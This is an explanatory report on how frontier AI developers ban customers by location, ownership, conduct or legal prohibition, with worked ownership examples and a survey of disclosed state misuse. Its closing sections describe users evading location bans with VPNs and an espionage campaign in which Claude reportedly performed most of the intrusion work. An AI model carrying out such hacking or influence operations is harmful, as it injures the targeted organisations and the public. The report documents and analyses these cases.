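# AI developers' own bans on customers controlled by adversary states

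## Who supplies frontier AI models and how suppliers refuse customers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can write software, answer questions, translate, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a handful of companies build them, including the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), and Google (Gemini). A frontier developer is a company that builds such models and sells access to them.

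Frontier AI developers mostly sell access to their models rather than copies. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer keeps in data centres that it or a cloud provider runs. When a customer in Lagos types a question, the question travels to one of those data centres, the model computes an answer there, and only the answer travels back. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes two ways of arranging this for businesses. A "global endpoint" sends each request to whatever region has spare capacity, while a "regional endpoint" keeps storage and processing inside a region that the customer picks. Customers have no further choice over where their requests are processed. Banning a customer is technically possible only because every request has to pass through machines run by the developer or a cloud provider, which can refuse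 to answer it.

A developer cannot cut off access to an open-weight model once it has published the parameters. Anyone with good enough hardware can download them, run the model privately and share copies. The developer may attach a licence that excludes certain users, but it cannot disable copies that have already been downloaded, and taking down the download link stops only people who can't find another copy.

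Customers can also copy a hosted model's abilities, though more slowly, by sending it a great many questions and training a second model to give similar answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but it becomes contentious when the customer is a rival. The rival gets a usually imperfect imitation of the model's abilities, not its parameters, but the developer can't take the answers back by closing the account. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gave distillation as one of the reasons for refusing companies under Chinese control.

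### Three routes to a model, and the contracts on each

The simplest way to use a frontier model is to open an account on a consumer website or phone app such as Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) permit use only in line with the Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries the company serves, and the rules of conduct. Users may not share an account, resell the service, use it to train a competing model or break export law. Anthropic may suspend anyone's access "at any time without notice", though a user who loses an account can appeal.

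Businesses mostly use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. A customer may build a product on the API and have its own users, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind both the customer and those users to the regions list and the conduct rules. The terms also ban reselling and training competing models unless Anthropic approves an exception, and these bans apply wherever the customer is based.

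Anthropic's API contract explains how it can refuse customers in more detail than its consumer contract does. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and activities. Anthropic may suspend service when it "reasonably believes or determines" that a customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking the rules, so it does not need proof. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for losses caused by the suspension. If it reasonably believes that the law forbids the sale, it can terminate the contract as soon as it gives notice. A customer who objects must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally and can then go to arbitration, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK and in San Francisco for everyone else.

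Anthropic can also end a business customer's contract for convenience, without giving a reason, on thirty days' notice. On paper, a developer with such a clause needs no grounds to drop an existing customer. Grounds matter mainly in deciding which new customers to refuse and which existing ones to cut off immediately.

The remaining route is through a reseller, which may be a cloud provider, a routing service or another intermediary that passes requests along. The developer may never deal with the final customer, so it has to apply its rules through a chain of contracts. In a contract document for Carahsoft, which sells software to American public bodies, Anthropic repeats the clause from its API terms almost word for word, including the list of regions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which sets out its current conduct rules, likewise applies to people who reach Claude "through cloud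 providers and authorized resellers" and to the end users of any product that contains Claude. The Russian business daily Kommersant reports in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) that the bar on organisations under Russian control also covers the app, the API and the cloud platforms. The rules are therefore much the same whichever route a customer uses, but compliance may be harder to check through a reseller because it puts one more company between the developer and the user.

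### Adversary states and unsupported regions

News reports about these bans often speak of "adversaries", and in the United States the word has an official meaning. eCFR's *Definitions*, a section of the government's running online edition of federal regulations, defines a foreign adversary as a foreign government or non-government person with a certain record. The Secretary of Commerce must have found "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to American national security or to the safety of Americans. eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* gives the list as it stood in August 2026:

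- China, including Hong Kong and Macau
- Cuba
- Iran
- North Korea
- Russia
- the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, under the label "Maduro Regime"

The last entry is a man and his regime, not Venezuela, so for an American developer the adversary states are the five governments listed before him. A developer based elsewhere would have to go by its own government's view of who is hostile.

The Secretary drew up this list solely for the purposes of a 2019 executive order on the information technology supply chain and the rules made under it. The order addresses foreign equipment and software that might endanger American users. The list does not by itself make it illegal for an American company to sell a chatbot subscription to an ordinary business in China, but other laws might prohibit such sales, depending on the country and the buyer. The Secretary may revise the list without prior notice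 or public comment.

An unsupported region is any country or territory missing from a developer's published list of the places it serves, and the developer refuses customers there. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits all five adversary states, as well as Hong Kong, Macau and Venezuela. It also omits Afghanistan, Belarus, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen, none of which are on the Commerce Department's adversary list.

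Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) that Belarus, Syria, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen were still unsupported in the text that took effect in November 2026. Sputnik and Kommersant both wrongly presented that text as a new restriction. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of the country list and found them identical.

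A country's absence from Anthropic's list of supported countries is weak evidence that the company is hostile to it. OpenAI's list for its API also leaves out the five adversary states, along with Belarus, Syria and Venezuela, but it includes thirteen countries that Anthropic's list lacks, among them Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Yemen. Both companies are American and subject to the same export and sanctions law, so the law is very unlikely to be the reason Anthropic leaves out Ethiopia. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic regards Ethiopia as an enemy. The company attributes its regional limits in general to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and doesn't give reasons for individual countries. Low demand, payment problems and the cost of local compliance are all plausible explanations.

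The distinction matters for Anthropic's ownership rule, which bars organisations because of who owns or controls them. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* describes the rule as covering countries the US classes as adversaries. Anthropic's own wording is broader and covers control from any jurisdiction where it does not permit its products. Read literally, the rule bars a Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian company. It is unclear whether Anthropic meant this or would act on it, since its announcement names only China as an example and the reasons it gives all concern authoritarian governments.

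### Four grounds for refusal

A developer can refuse a sale because of the customer's location, ownership or conduct, or because the law forbids it. Reports often treat these grounds as one, understandably, since several can apply to the same customer. But the grounds require different evidence, and a customer can fix some far more easily than others.

Location restrictions can depend on where a company is registered as well as where a person is. According to Meduza, Anthropic's rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one, and those companies' employees, even those who work abroad. The rules therefore exclude a programmer in Berlin who is employed by a Moscow company.

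Checking a customer's ownership means identifying its shareholders and sometimes looking beyond them. Control is the power to direct an organisation's decisions, and it can exist without a majority of the shares. The Commerce Department's regulation, which has its own test for when an adversary controls a company, counts such power "whether or not exercised", including when it comes from a dominant minority stake, board seats, a special share or a contract. The customer's prompts may not reveal any of this.

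Of the grounds for refusing a customer, conduct depends least on who the customer is. Anthropic's Usage Policy covers how people use Claude and does not ban any industry as such. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and may respond to a suspected violation by issuing a warning, slowing the service, or suspending or closing the account. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had all used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which the policy prohibits for all of them.

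Attribution is the judgement that a particular state or group is behind an activity, for example that a propaganda office rather than a marketing agency ran a network of fake accounts. Investigators usually have to infer this from traces such as connection records, working hours, language and choice of targets, and they can get it wrong. A developer can close the customer's account without attribution, because running fake accounts breaks the rules whoever does it. It needs attribution only to say that a state was responsible or to treat the customer differently for that reason.

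Unlike the other grounds for refusing a customer, legal prohibition leaves the developer no choice. It often rests on a government listing, which names a firm or person and legally restricts dealings with them. For example, the US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods and technology without a licence. Anthropic's API terms extend the obligation to its customers, who may not give access to people, entities or countries under US sanctions. Legal prohibition overlaps heavily with refusal by location. A ban is voluntary only to the extent that the developer refuses sales the law would have allowed. Sanctions would keep Claude out of North Korea anyway, so the country's absence from Anthropic's country list is almost no evidence of the company's own policy.

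Heron Freight, a hypothetical company, shows that one ground for refusing a customer can apply when others don't. It writes shipping software in Singapore, where it is registered and has its office and all forty of its staff. A holding company headquartered in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of it. Heron uses Claude to translate customs forms. No government has listed Heron or its parent, and no law forbids selling Heron access to Claude.

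Singapore is on Anthropic's list of supported regions, so Heron passes on location. It also passes on conduct, because customs forms are harmless, and by assumption it passes on the law. It fails on ownership, because a company from an unsupported region owns more than half of it. A developer that checked only where its customers were would accept Heron as a customer.

Suppose the Shenzhen parent then cuts its stake to 45 percent but keeps the right to appoint most of the directors. The parent still controls Heron, so Heron should still fail the developer's check, but someone would have to read the shareholder agreement to see this. If the founders instead bought the parent out entirely, and a year later one of their engineers started using Claude's answers to train a rival model, Heron would be breaking its contract even though its ownership was no longer a problem. If the Commerce Department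 put Heron on the Entity List for something it had shipped, the developer would have to ask its lawyers whether it could keep serving Heron at all, even if Heron's owners, office and customs forms had not changed.

Anthropic's refusal may do Heron little harm if a reseller will sell it Claude without asking about Shenzhen, or if an open-weight model translates customs forms just as well. Anthropic also turned Heron away when no government had named it, which raises the question of how a company's private ban relates to government lists. If developers can refuse customers that the law would let them serve, they could in principle also refuse parties that break an international agreement on AI, even with no statute requiring it. That practice is called voluntary treaty enforcement here, and it is an open question whether it could work.

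## Bans based on where a customer is and who owns it

The simplest bans depend only on location. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud platform, allowed them and their users to use the service only in the countries and regions that Anthropic supported at the time, regardless of who owned the customer.

A rule like this can be in a contract for years without stopping many people. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government blocked the app, but developers there could still use OpenAI's models through the API and build products on them. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* calls the API a back door. In June 2024 OpenAI sent memos to developers in China saying that it would soon block their access. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the memos from screenshots on social media and quoted a statement from an OpenAI spokeswoman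 that the company was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it did not support. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July and names North Korea, Iran and Russia as other countries missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries. *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* (2024), a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds Cuba.

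The block took effect on schedule, and OpenAI gave no specific reason for it. OpenAI's policy on who could use the API was the same on 10 July as on 8 July, but the company had begun blocking access. BNN Bloomberg reports that two Chinese competitors, Alibaba and the Tencent-backed developer Zhipu AI, had posted notices before the cut-off encouraging OpenAI's customers to switch to their models.

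A traffic block uses the internet address of each incoming request, which shows roughly what country it came from. This works poorly against a company with offices in several countries. A Chinese group can set up a subsidiary in Singapore, hire staff there, pay from a Singapore bank account and send all its requests from Singapore. The group hasn't disguised anything, and a developer that checks only location will serve it.

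### Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude such subsidiaries. The announced change covers organisations, wherever they operate, whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where Anthropic does not permit its products. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, Anthropic applied the change immediately.

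The word "includes" makes majority ownership only one example of control. A company that is 30 percent Chinese-owned can still fall under the rule if that stake comes with the power to run the company. Press coverage tended to lead with the ownership threshold, which makes the rule look simpler than it is. Most of the difficulties below come from the broader test of control.

Anthropic's main argument is that a government such as China's can legally compel a company under its jurisdiction to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and the company can in turn give orders to its foreign subsidiary. In Anthropic's view, the preferences of the subsidiary's staff and the country they work in make little difference. It says a subsidiary might use Claude to develop applications that end up serving a hostile military or intelligence service. The subsidiary might also use distillation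 to advance its parent's AI models and compete worldwide with companies based in the United States and allied countries.

These concerns don't all support the same rule. If the concern is compulsion, control is the right thing to check, and a majority stake is just a convenient sign of it. An ownership rule fits distillation less well, because a company in California can distil Claude too and a Chinese-owned hotel chain is unlikely to try. The risk of military use depends heavily on what the subsidiary does and who its parent's customers are, and a shareholder register shows neither. An ownership rule does have the practical advantage that a developer can ask about ownership before the customer sends any requests.

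It is unclear how many companies had been using the loophole. Anthropic wrote that companies from restricted regions continued to get access through subsidiaries, but gave no number. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that serve to get around controls and acquire American technology in general, not only Claude.

### The 2026 wording and when it appeared

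Anthropic restated the rule in the Supported Regions Policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) paraphrases the policy as excluding any organisation that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there.

The clearest change from the 2025 announcement is that owners can now be people. The 2025 ownership threshold counted only shares held by companies. Suppose a businesswoman in Shenzhen personally owned 90 percent of a Singapore firm. Her shares would not have counted toward the threshold, though Anthropic could still have refused the firm under the announcement's general sentence about control, because she plainly controls it from Shenzhen. Under the 2026 wording, her stake is enough by itself for Anthropic to refuse the firm.

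The 2026 wording also lists control as a ground for a ban, separate from majority ownership. The 2025 wording only implied this through the word "includes".

Anthropic called the update a clarification of its existing policy, which seems fair for most customers. It is quite hard to think of a company that the 2026 wording excludes but the general sentence of 2025 did not. One example is a Singapore firm in which four hundred private investors in China together own 55 percent in small stakes, while a local manager runs the business and nobody in China can direct her. People in an unsupported region own a majority of the firm, but they don't control it and none of them is a company.

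The date when the wider wording appeared is harder to establish. The announcement of 4 September 2025 does not include that wording. Meduza found the same countries in the page's versions of 12 May and November 2026 and concluded that the page had not changed at all. If that is right, the wider wording was in force by 12 May and did not change in November.

This calls for some caution because Anthropic said in October that it was updating the page to clarify it, which suggests that the page did change. Meduza may have compared the country lists more closely than the surrounding paragraphs, or Anthropic may have published the clarification months before announcing it in October. In its headline, Meduza dates the rule to "last year", which is true of the ban on Chinese-owned companies but doesn't show that the 2025 rule counted shares held by individuals. The best estimate, which rests on Meduza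 alone, is that the wider wording appeared between September 2025 and May 2026.

### Seven ownership structures

The table shows how far the 2026 wording goes by giving the most likely result for seven invented companies. In every case, the relevant owners are Chinese, no government has listed the company or its owners, and the company wants Claude for ordinary office work.

| Structure | Share held from China | Likely result |
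|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | 100% | Excluded |
| European carmaker with a Chinese majority owner | 80% | Excluded |
| Joint venture between a Chinese and a German company | 50% | Depends on who has control |
| Chain of two 60 percent stakes | 36% by multiplication | Excluded, because of control |
| Dutch firm with two unrelated Chinese investors | 30% each, 60% together | Probably excluded |
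| Beijing-based firm with mostly foreign shareholders | Under 50% | Excluded, because of place |
| Singapore firm whose Chinese owners live in Singapore | 100% by citizenship, 0% by residence | Probably allowed |

Anthropic wrote the rule for cases like the Singapore subsidiary. The ban would still apply if the Chinese parent owned all of a Dutch holding company that owned all of the subsidiary, because the parent would indirectly own 100 percent of the subsidiary.

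The European carmaker is also banned, though many people would find this less intuitive. Its headquarters, factories and engineers are all in Europe, and the 20 percent of its shares that its Chinese parent doesn't own trade on a European stock exchange. But majority ownership is enough to trigger the ban, even if the parent leaves the carmaker's managers alone. To escape the ban, the parent would have to sell 30 percent of the company's shares, reducing its stake to exactly half, and give up any other means of directing the company. The 2025 announcement mentions no exception for companies with independent boards and no procedure for requesting one.

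It is less clear how the ban affects the carmaker's employees. Kommersant reports that the ban on organisations under Russian control applies regardless of where their staff live or what citizenship they hold, and the same presumably goes for a Chinese-controlled firm. This plainly covers an engineer who uses Claude to design a gearbox at work. It is unclear whether she may keep a private subscription to plan her holidays, because Meduza lists employees only under companies registered in an unsupported region, and the carmaker is registered in Europe.

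#### Joint ventures and chains of companies

In the joint venture, a Chinese company and a German company each hold 500,000 of a million shares. Half is neither a majority nor "more than 50%", so the Chinese stake doesn't exceed the ownership threshold under either wording. Official 50 percent rules usually start at exactly half and would cover it. If the German company sold a single share to the Chinese company, the Chinese stake would rise to 50.0001 percent and Anthropic's rule would exclude the venture.

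The remaining question is control, which Anthropic's announcement does not define. Each partner can block the other, so neither can direct the venture alone. A veto is hardly "control", but joint venture agreements usually grant more than a veto. The Chinese partner may choose the chief executive, or its chairman may have the deciding vote when the board is tied. Either would be a good reason to exclude the venture. If the agreement gives each partner only a veto, the announcement's wording doesn't settle whether the ban applies, and Anthropic would have to decide whether a Chinese veto worries it.

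In a chain of two 60 percent stakes, a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Munich. One way to work out the Beijing company's stake in the Munich firm is to multiply: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 percent. That is its share of any profit the Munich firm pays out through the chain, but it is a bad measure of power. With 60 percent of the votes, the Beijing company can appoint the Singapore company's board, and that board can cast 60 percent of the votes in the Munich firm, so the Beijing company controls both.

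Anthropic does not explain how it calculates indirect ownership. If it only multiplied the stakes along the chain, a parent could escape the rule by adding holding companies, which would reopen the loophole Anthropic set out to close. Three 60 percent stakes in a row multiply to 21.6 percent, and two 51 percent stakes to about 26 percent, yet the parent keeps control in both cases. The separate test of control prevents this evasion, and it makes the answer for the Munich firm fairly clear.

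In a single chain of ownership, multiplying the stakes can never identify a majority owner that a step-by-step test misses. No stake exceeds 100 percent, so the product can be above one half only if every stake is. Multiplication can identify one that the step-by-step test misses when an owner has two routes to the same firm. Say the Beijing company owns 40 percent of the Munich firm directly, along with 40 percent of a Singapore company that owns the remaining 60 percent. A Singaporean family owns the rest of the Singapore company and runs it. The Beijing company's economic share of the Munich firm is then 0.40 + (0.40 × 0.60) = 64 percent, but the family appoints the Singapore company's board and can outvote the Beijing company in the Munich firm. Anthropic would exclude the Munich firm if it multiplies stakes but not if it tests each step, and in its published explanation Anthropic doesn't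 say which method it uses.

#### Investors who do not act together

The Dutch firm has two Chinese investors who have never met, a battery maker in Shenzhen and a fund in Shanghai. Each holds 30 percent. The Dutch founders hold the other 40 percent and run the company. Neither Chinese investor has control on its own, so whether the ban covers the firm depends on whether their stakes are counted together.

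Read literally, both wordings add together the stakes of unconnected investors. The 2025 sentence refers to ownership "by companies", in the plural, and does not require those companies to be connected, while the 2026 wording refers to people or organisations. The plural could just be a natural way of writing about many cases at once, as in "children taught by their parents". But Anthropic's argument about compulsion supports adding the stakes together, because one government could order two unconnected investors to vote the same way, and together they would have 60 percent.

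That argument is weaker if a fund in Ethiopia, also an unsupported region, replaces the one in Shanghai. Investors from unsupported regions still hold 60 percent, so the literal reading still bans the firm, even though no single government has authority over both investors.

#### Headquarters, residence and citizenship

The policy excludes the Beijing-based firm because its headquarters are in an unsupported region, even if American and European funds own 85 percent of it. Incorporating in an offshore financial centre would not change this, because the policy covers firms that are either incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region.

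The Beijing firm's foreign subsidiaries have the same problem. Suppose it wholly owns a design studio in Milan. The 2025 sentence refers to the owning company's headquarters, which are in Beijing, so the American pension savers who ultimately own most of the studio don't count. This fits the argument about compulsion, since Chinese authorities can pressure managers in Beijing whoever holds the shares.

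A firm in this position could try to avoid the ban by moving its headquarters to Singapore. The summaries of the policy don't explain what counts as a headquarters. It could be the address on the firm's letterhead or the city where its directors meet. A company that moved either of these but left its founders and 900 engineers in Beijing would be hard to classify. If those founders kept special shares with most of the votes, the test of control would still exclude the company.

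The last structure is the most uncertain, and probably the most common of the difficult ones. Three Chinese citizens living in Singapore founded a software company there, and each owns a third. The 2025 numerical sentence does not apply, because the owners are people rather than companies. The general sentence covers control "from" an unsupported jurisdiction, but the founders run their company from Singapore.

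Reports of the 2026 wording disagree on whether the rule depends on where a firm's owners live or on their citizenship. EconoTimes refers to people or organisations "there", meaning in the unsupported region. A second article from the same outlet, *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), describes the excluded firms as overseas companies controlled from those areas. On both accounts the rule depends on residence, and the founders may use Claude. But Vesti's *Anthropic закрыла доступ к Claude для бизнеса, связанного с Россией* (2026), a report from Russian state television, says that the rule covers firms that citizens of unsupported states own or control, which would exclude the founders. Kommersant and Meduza refer to people "from" unsupported places, which could mean either residence or citizenship.

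Residence is the more likely meaning. It matches the 2025 announcement and the rest of the policy, which is about where people and companies are. A citizenship test would also exclude a company whose founder left Shanghai as a child and never gave up her passport. The stricter reading still has some merit, because a government can put pressure on citizens abroad through their relatives or property at home, and Anthropic argued that moving abroad doesn't free a company from such pressure. Users' accounts of identity checks don't settle the question, since some lost access after showing a Chinese passport and others kept their access.

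If residence decides the matter, the company's status can change without any shares changing hands. If one founder moves back to Shenzhen, a third of the company is owned by someone in an unsupported region. If a second founder follows, that share rises to two thirds and the ban applies to the company.

### What other developers' terms cover

Anthropic seems to have been the only developer with such a ban in September 2025. TRT World quoted a commentator who called it the first formal, public ban of its kind from a major American AI company, and The Decoder also described Anthropic as the first major US lab to impose one. Both reports are more than a year old, so they don't show what other developers' contracts contain now.

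OpenAI's known restrictions concern where customers are and how they reach its models. They include its list of supported countries and its 2024 traffic block. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI also reviews outside services that connect users directly to its models, such as routing services. According to EconoTimes, these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This review could make it harder to reach OpenAI's models from an unsupported country through a middleman. None of these restrictions concerns who owns the customer, so a Singapore subsidiary with a Chinese parent could satisfy them all.

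It is uncertain whether Google, Microsoft, xAI or Meta has an ownership rule today, or whether OpenAI has added one to its contracts without announcing it. An ownership rule would exclude the European carmaker even though it is in a supported country and the law permits the developer to serve it. A list of supported countries is not an ownership rule, even if it leaves out China. Neither is a promise to obey export and sanctions law, although that law may itself take ownership into account.

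Google also sells other companies' models, which may come with their own restrictions. Anthropic's restrictions also apply when cloud platforms sell Claude, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could be a legitimate Google cloud customer and still not be allowed to use Claude there. A customer's ownership matters less in practice for models whose parameters Meta publishes.

### Whether the ban protects Anthropic from competitors

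One of Anthropic's stated concerns was that Chinese-controlled companies would compete with American ones. A cynic could conclude that Anthropic is keeping its product from rivals and calling it national security. Alibaba, for example, develops its own AI models and is the sort of large group that might also want to buy Claude through a foreign subsidiary.

Anthropic has a financial reason to keep out customers likely to distill its models. In a prospectus filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, it warned that distillation could erode what sets its models apart and let competitors launch products at lower cost, as summarised by Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*.

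However, a rule designed to hold back competitors would probably look different. Anthropic already had such a rule, a ban on training competing models that was in its terms by March 2024 and applied to customers everywhere. The ownership rule excludes many firms that don't compete with Anthropic, such as the carmaker and the design studio in Milan, and does nothing about rivals in supported countries.

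The best answer to this is that distillation is hard to detect. A developer may see only a large number of ordinary-looking questions, so it might ban a whole class of customers in advance, even though most of them are harmless, if that class contains the rivals it fears most. This is plausible, so the breadth of the rule doesn't prove a pure motive.

But a ban this broad is expensive. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company would lose revenue and that rivals could win some of the business, as Outlook Business reports. The events of 2024 suggest that some of those rivals would be Chinese. Alibaba and Zhipu began advertising for OpenAI's customers before OpenAI's block started, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* links the absence of ChatGPT from China to the growth of Chinese models. If Anthropic wanted to weaken Chinese competitors, the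 ban could work against that aim by sending them customers.

Fear of regulators and bad publicity seems a more convincing commercial motive. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could face regulatory action, reputational harm and lost business if it failed, or even appeared to fail, to keep foreign state actors away from its technology. It also warns that the US government might restrict sales to customers associated with China. A company that expects to lose those customers anyway gives up less by dropping them early, and it may earn some goodwill in Washington.

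Kommersant also reports that Anthropic attributed the 2026 tightening to its preparations for a stock market listing, which required it to stop earning revenue from customers who broke the regional policy. This report calls for caution, because neither EconoTimes nor Meduza mentions that explanation in covering the same update. The explanation isn't absurd, though. Anthropic disclosed that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That figure covers violations of every kind, so companies with barred owners accounted for at most that share.

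Anthropic's commercial interests and its stated security concerns both favour excluding Chinese-controlled companies, so the rule's existence can't show which mattered more, but its enforcement record might. If Anthropic turned away carmakers and hotel chains as readily as AI laboratories, fear of competitors would be a poor explanation. A commercial motive would look much more likely if it pursued only the laboratories, although distillation is a security concern for Anthropic as well as a commercial one. No such record is public, and according to EconoTimes, Anthropic had not released even a total for the accounts it had closed by 12 November 2026.

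## Closing accounts linked to state hacking and influence operations

A developer can use an ownership rule to refuse a company that has never sent it a request, but closing an account for conduct requires evidence of what the customer did or tried to do. The customer can be in any country. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes propaganda work for Russian and Iranian institutions. It also describes cases from countries that are not adversary states: a French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, an Istanbul technology firm selling an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, and an influence campaign that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic closed the accounts in all of these cases.

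When a developer closes the account of a user in an adversary state, that user has usually already got past a location ban. Anthropic does not serve Iran, so the Iranian propagandists were breaking its location rule whatever they typed. They got in with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, services that make a connection appear to come from another country. A Russian procurement manager who used Claude to source goods for defence customers also relied on VPNs.

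### From detection to publication

An investigation starts with an automated alarm or a tip. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to find 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure isn't limited to state groups. Tips often come from other companies. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a lead from Meta started the investigation of a user, probably in Russia, who wrote for African news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned operator who had returned to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to someone mass-producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

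Investigators then look for the rest of the operation by comparing accounts for shared connections and reused instructions, and by searching the web for text that users generated. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had produced seven short posts with a single prompt. It found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

A developer can close accounts at any point during an investigation. Closing the first account immediately may alert whoever holds the others, but waiting lets a hacking campaign continue. In September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days mapping a hacking campaign and banned accounts as it found them. A developer can also ban an account before it identifies who is behind it, or without ever doing so. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a user in China who was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon, whose account the company banned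 although it could not tie the user to a specific organisation.

The developer may also warn victims and governments. Anthropic notified organisations affected by the 2025 campaign "as appropriate" and contacted the authorities, but it has not published how many of the roughly 30 targets it warned. Developers also share technical traces with one another and with social media companies, which can remove fake accounts that developers cannot.

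Publishing a case is the last step, and developers don't always take it. Anthropic announced the 2025 campaign about two months after detecting it. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they aren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of misuse comes from China or any other country.

### What a developer sees and what a government sees

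A model developer may see an influence operation while it is being planned, whereas a social media company usually first sees it when the posts appear. Developers may also see details that a foreign intelligence service would normally have to work hard to learn. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help polishing internal status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies named their employers in conversation with Claude and left official branding in document footers. After a rocket test that seems to have failed, weapons builders in northern Yemen returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

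A developer usually can't see what happens to text after it leaves its platform. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts, probably in China, that had drafted emails inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations, but it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. Users' own claims of success are poor evidence, since many are reporting to a boss or a client and have reason to exaggerate. The Istanbul firm's dashboards showed millions of views for one Malaysian official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

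Unlike AI developers, governments can intercept calls, recruit informants, and compel banks and internet companies to hand over records. They also hear from the victims of many attacks, so they may recognise a group from servers it used against somebody else. A developer knows about those attacks only if someone publishes or shares the details. When Anthropic identified a Russian espionage group in 2026, it pointed to public reporting that linked the same hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

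### The main disclosures since 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI made the first prominent disclosure in February 2024. They reported that two state-affiliated hacking groups from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft already tracked all five and supplied the names. OpenAI closed the accounts but did not say how many there were. The effect seems to have been small, since the groups mostly wanted research, translation and help with code, and Microsoft had found no significant attacks that relied on the models. Models were far weaker in early 2024 than they are today, so this is a poor guide to how much they can help a hacker now.

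Google published its first detailed report on state use of Gemini in January 2025. The report gave counts of groups and countries but not of accounts. Google found government-backed users from more than 20 countries, with Iranian groups the heaviest users, and concluded that Gemini made the groups faster without giving them new abilities. Google says it disables accounts it links to such groups. In November 2025, it reported that Russian military hackers had used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, against targets in Ukraine, which closing Gemini accounts would not have stopped.

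OpenAI's February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers two operations that appeared to come from China, one of them apparently for surveillance. In its June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, four of the ten cases were probably Chinese, and others had potential links to Russia and Iran. The October report, which has the same title as June's, covers a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used to seek help with phishing, as well as a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban.

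#### The hacking campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most disputed case. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, for attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say how many there were.

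In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attribution. A day later, it corrected the announcement's claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by wrongly stating that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when 30 was the number of targets.

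#### OpenAI's cases in 2026

OpenAI banned a single account whose user it links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but the most popular image that OpenAI found from the campaign on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

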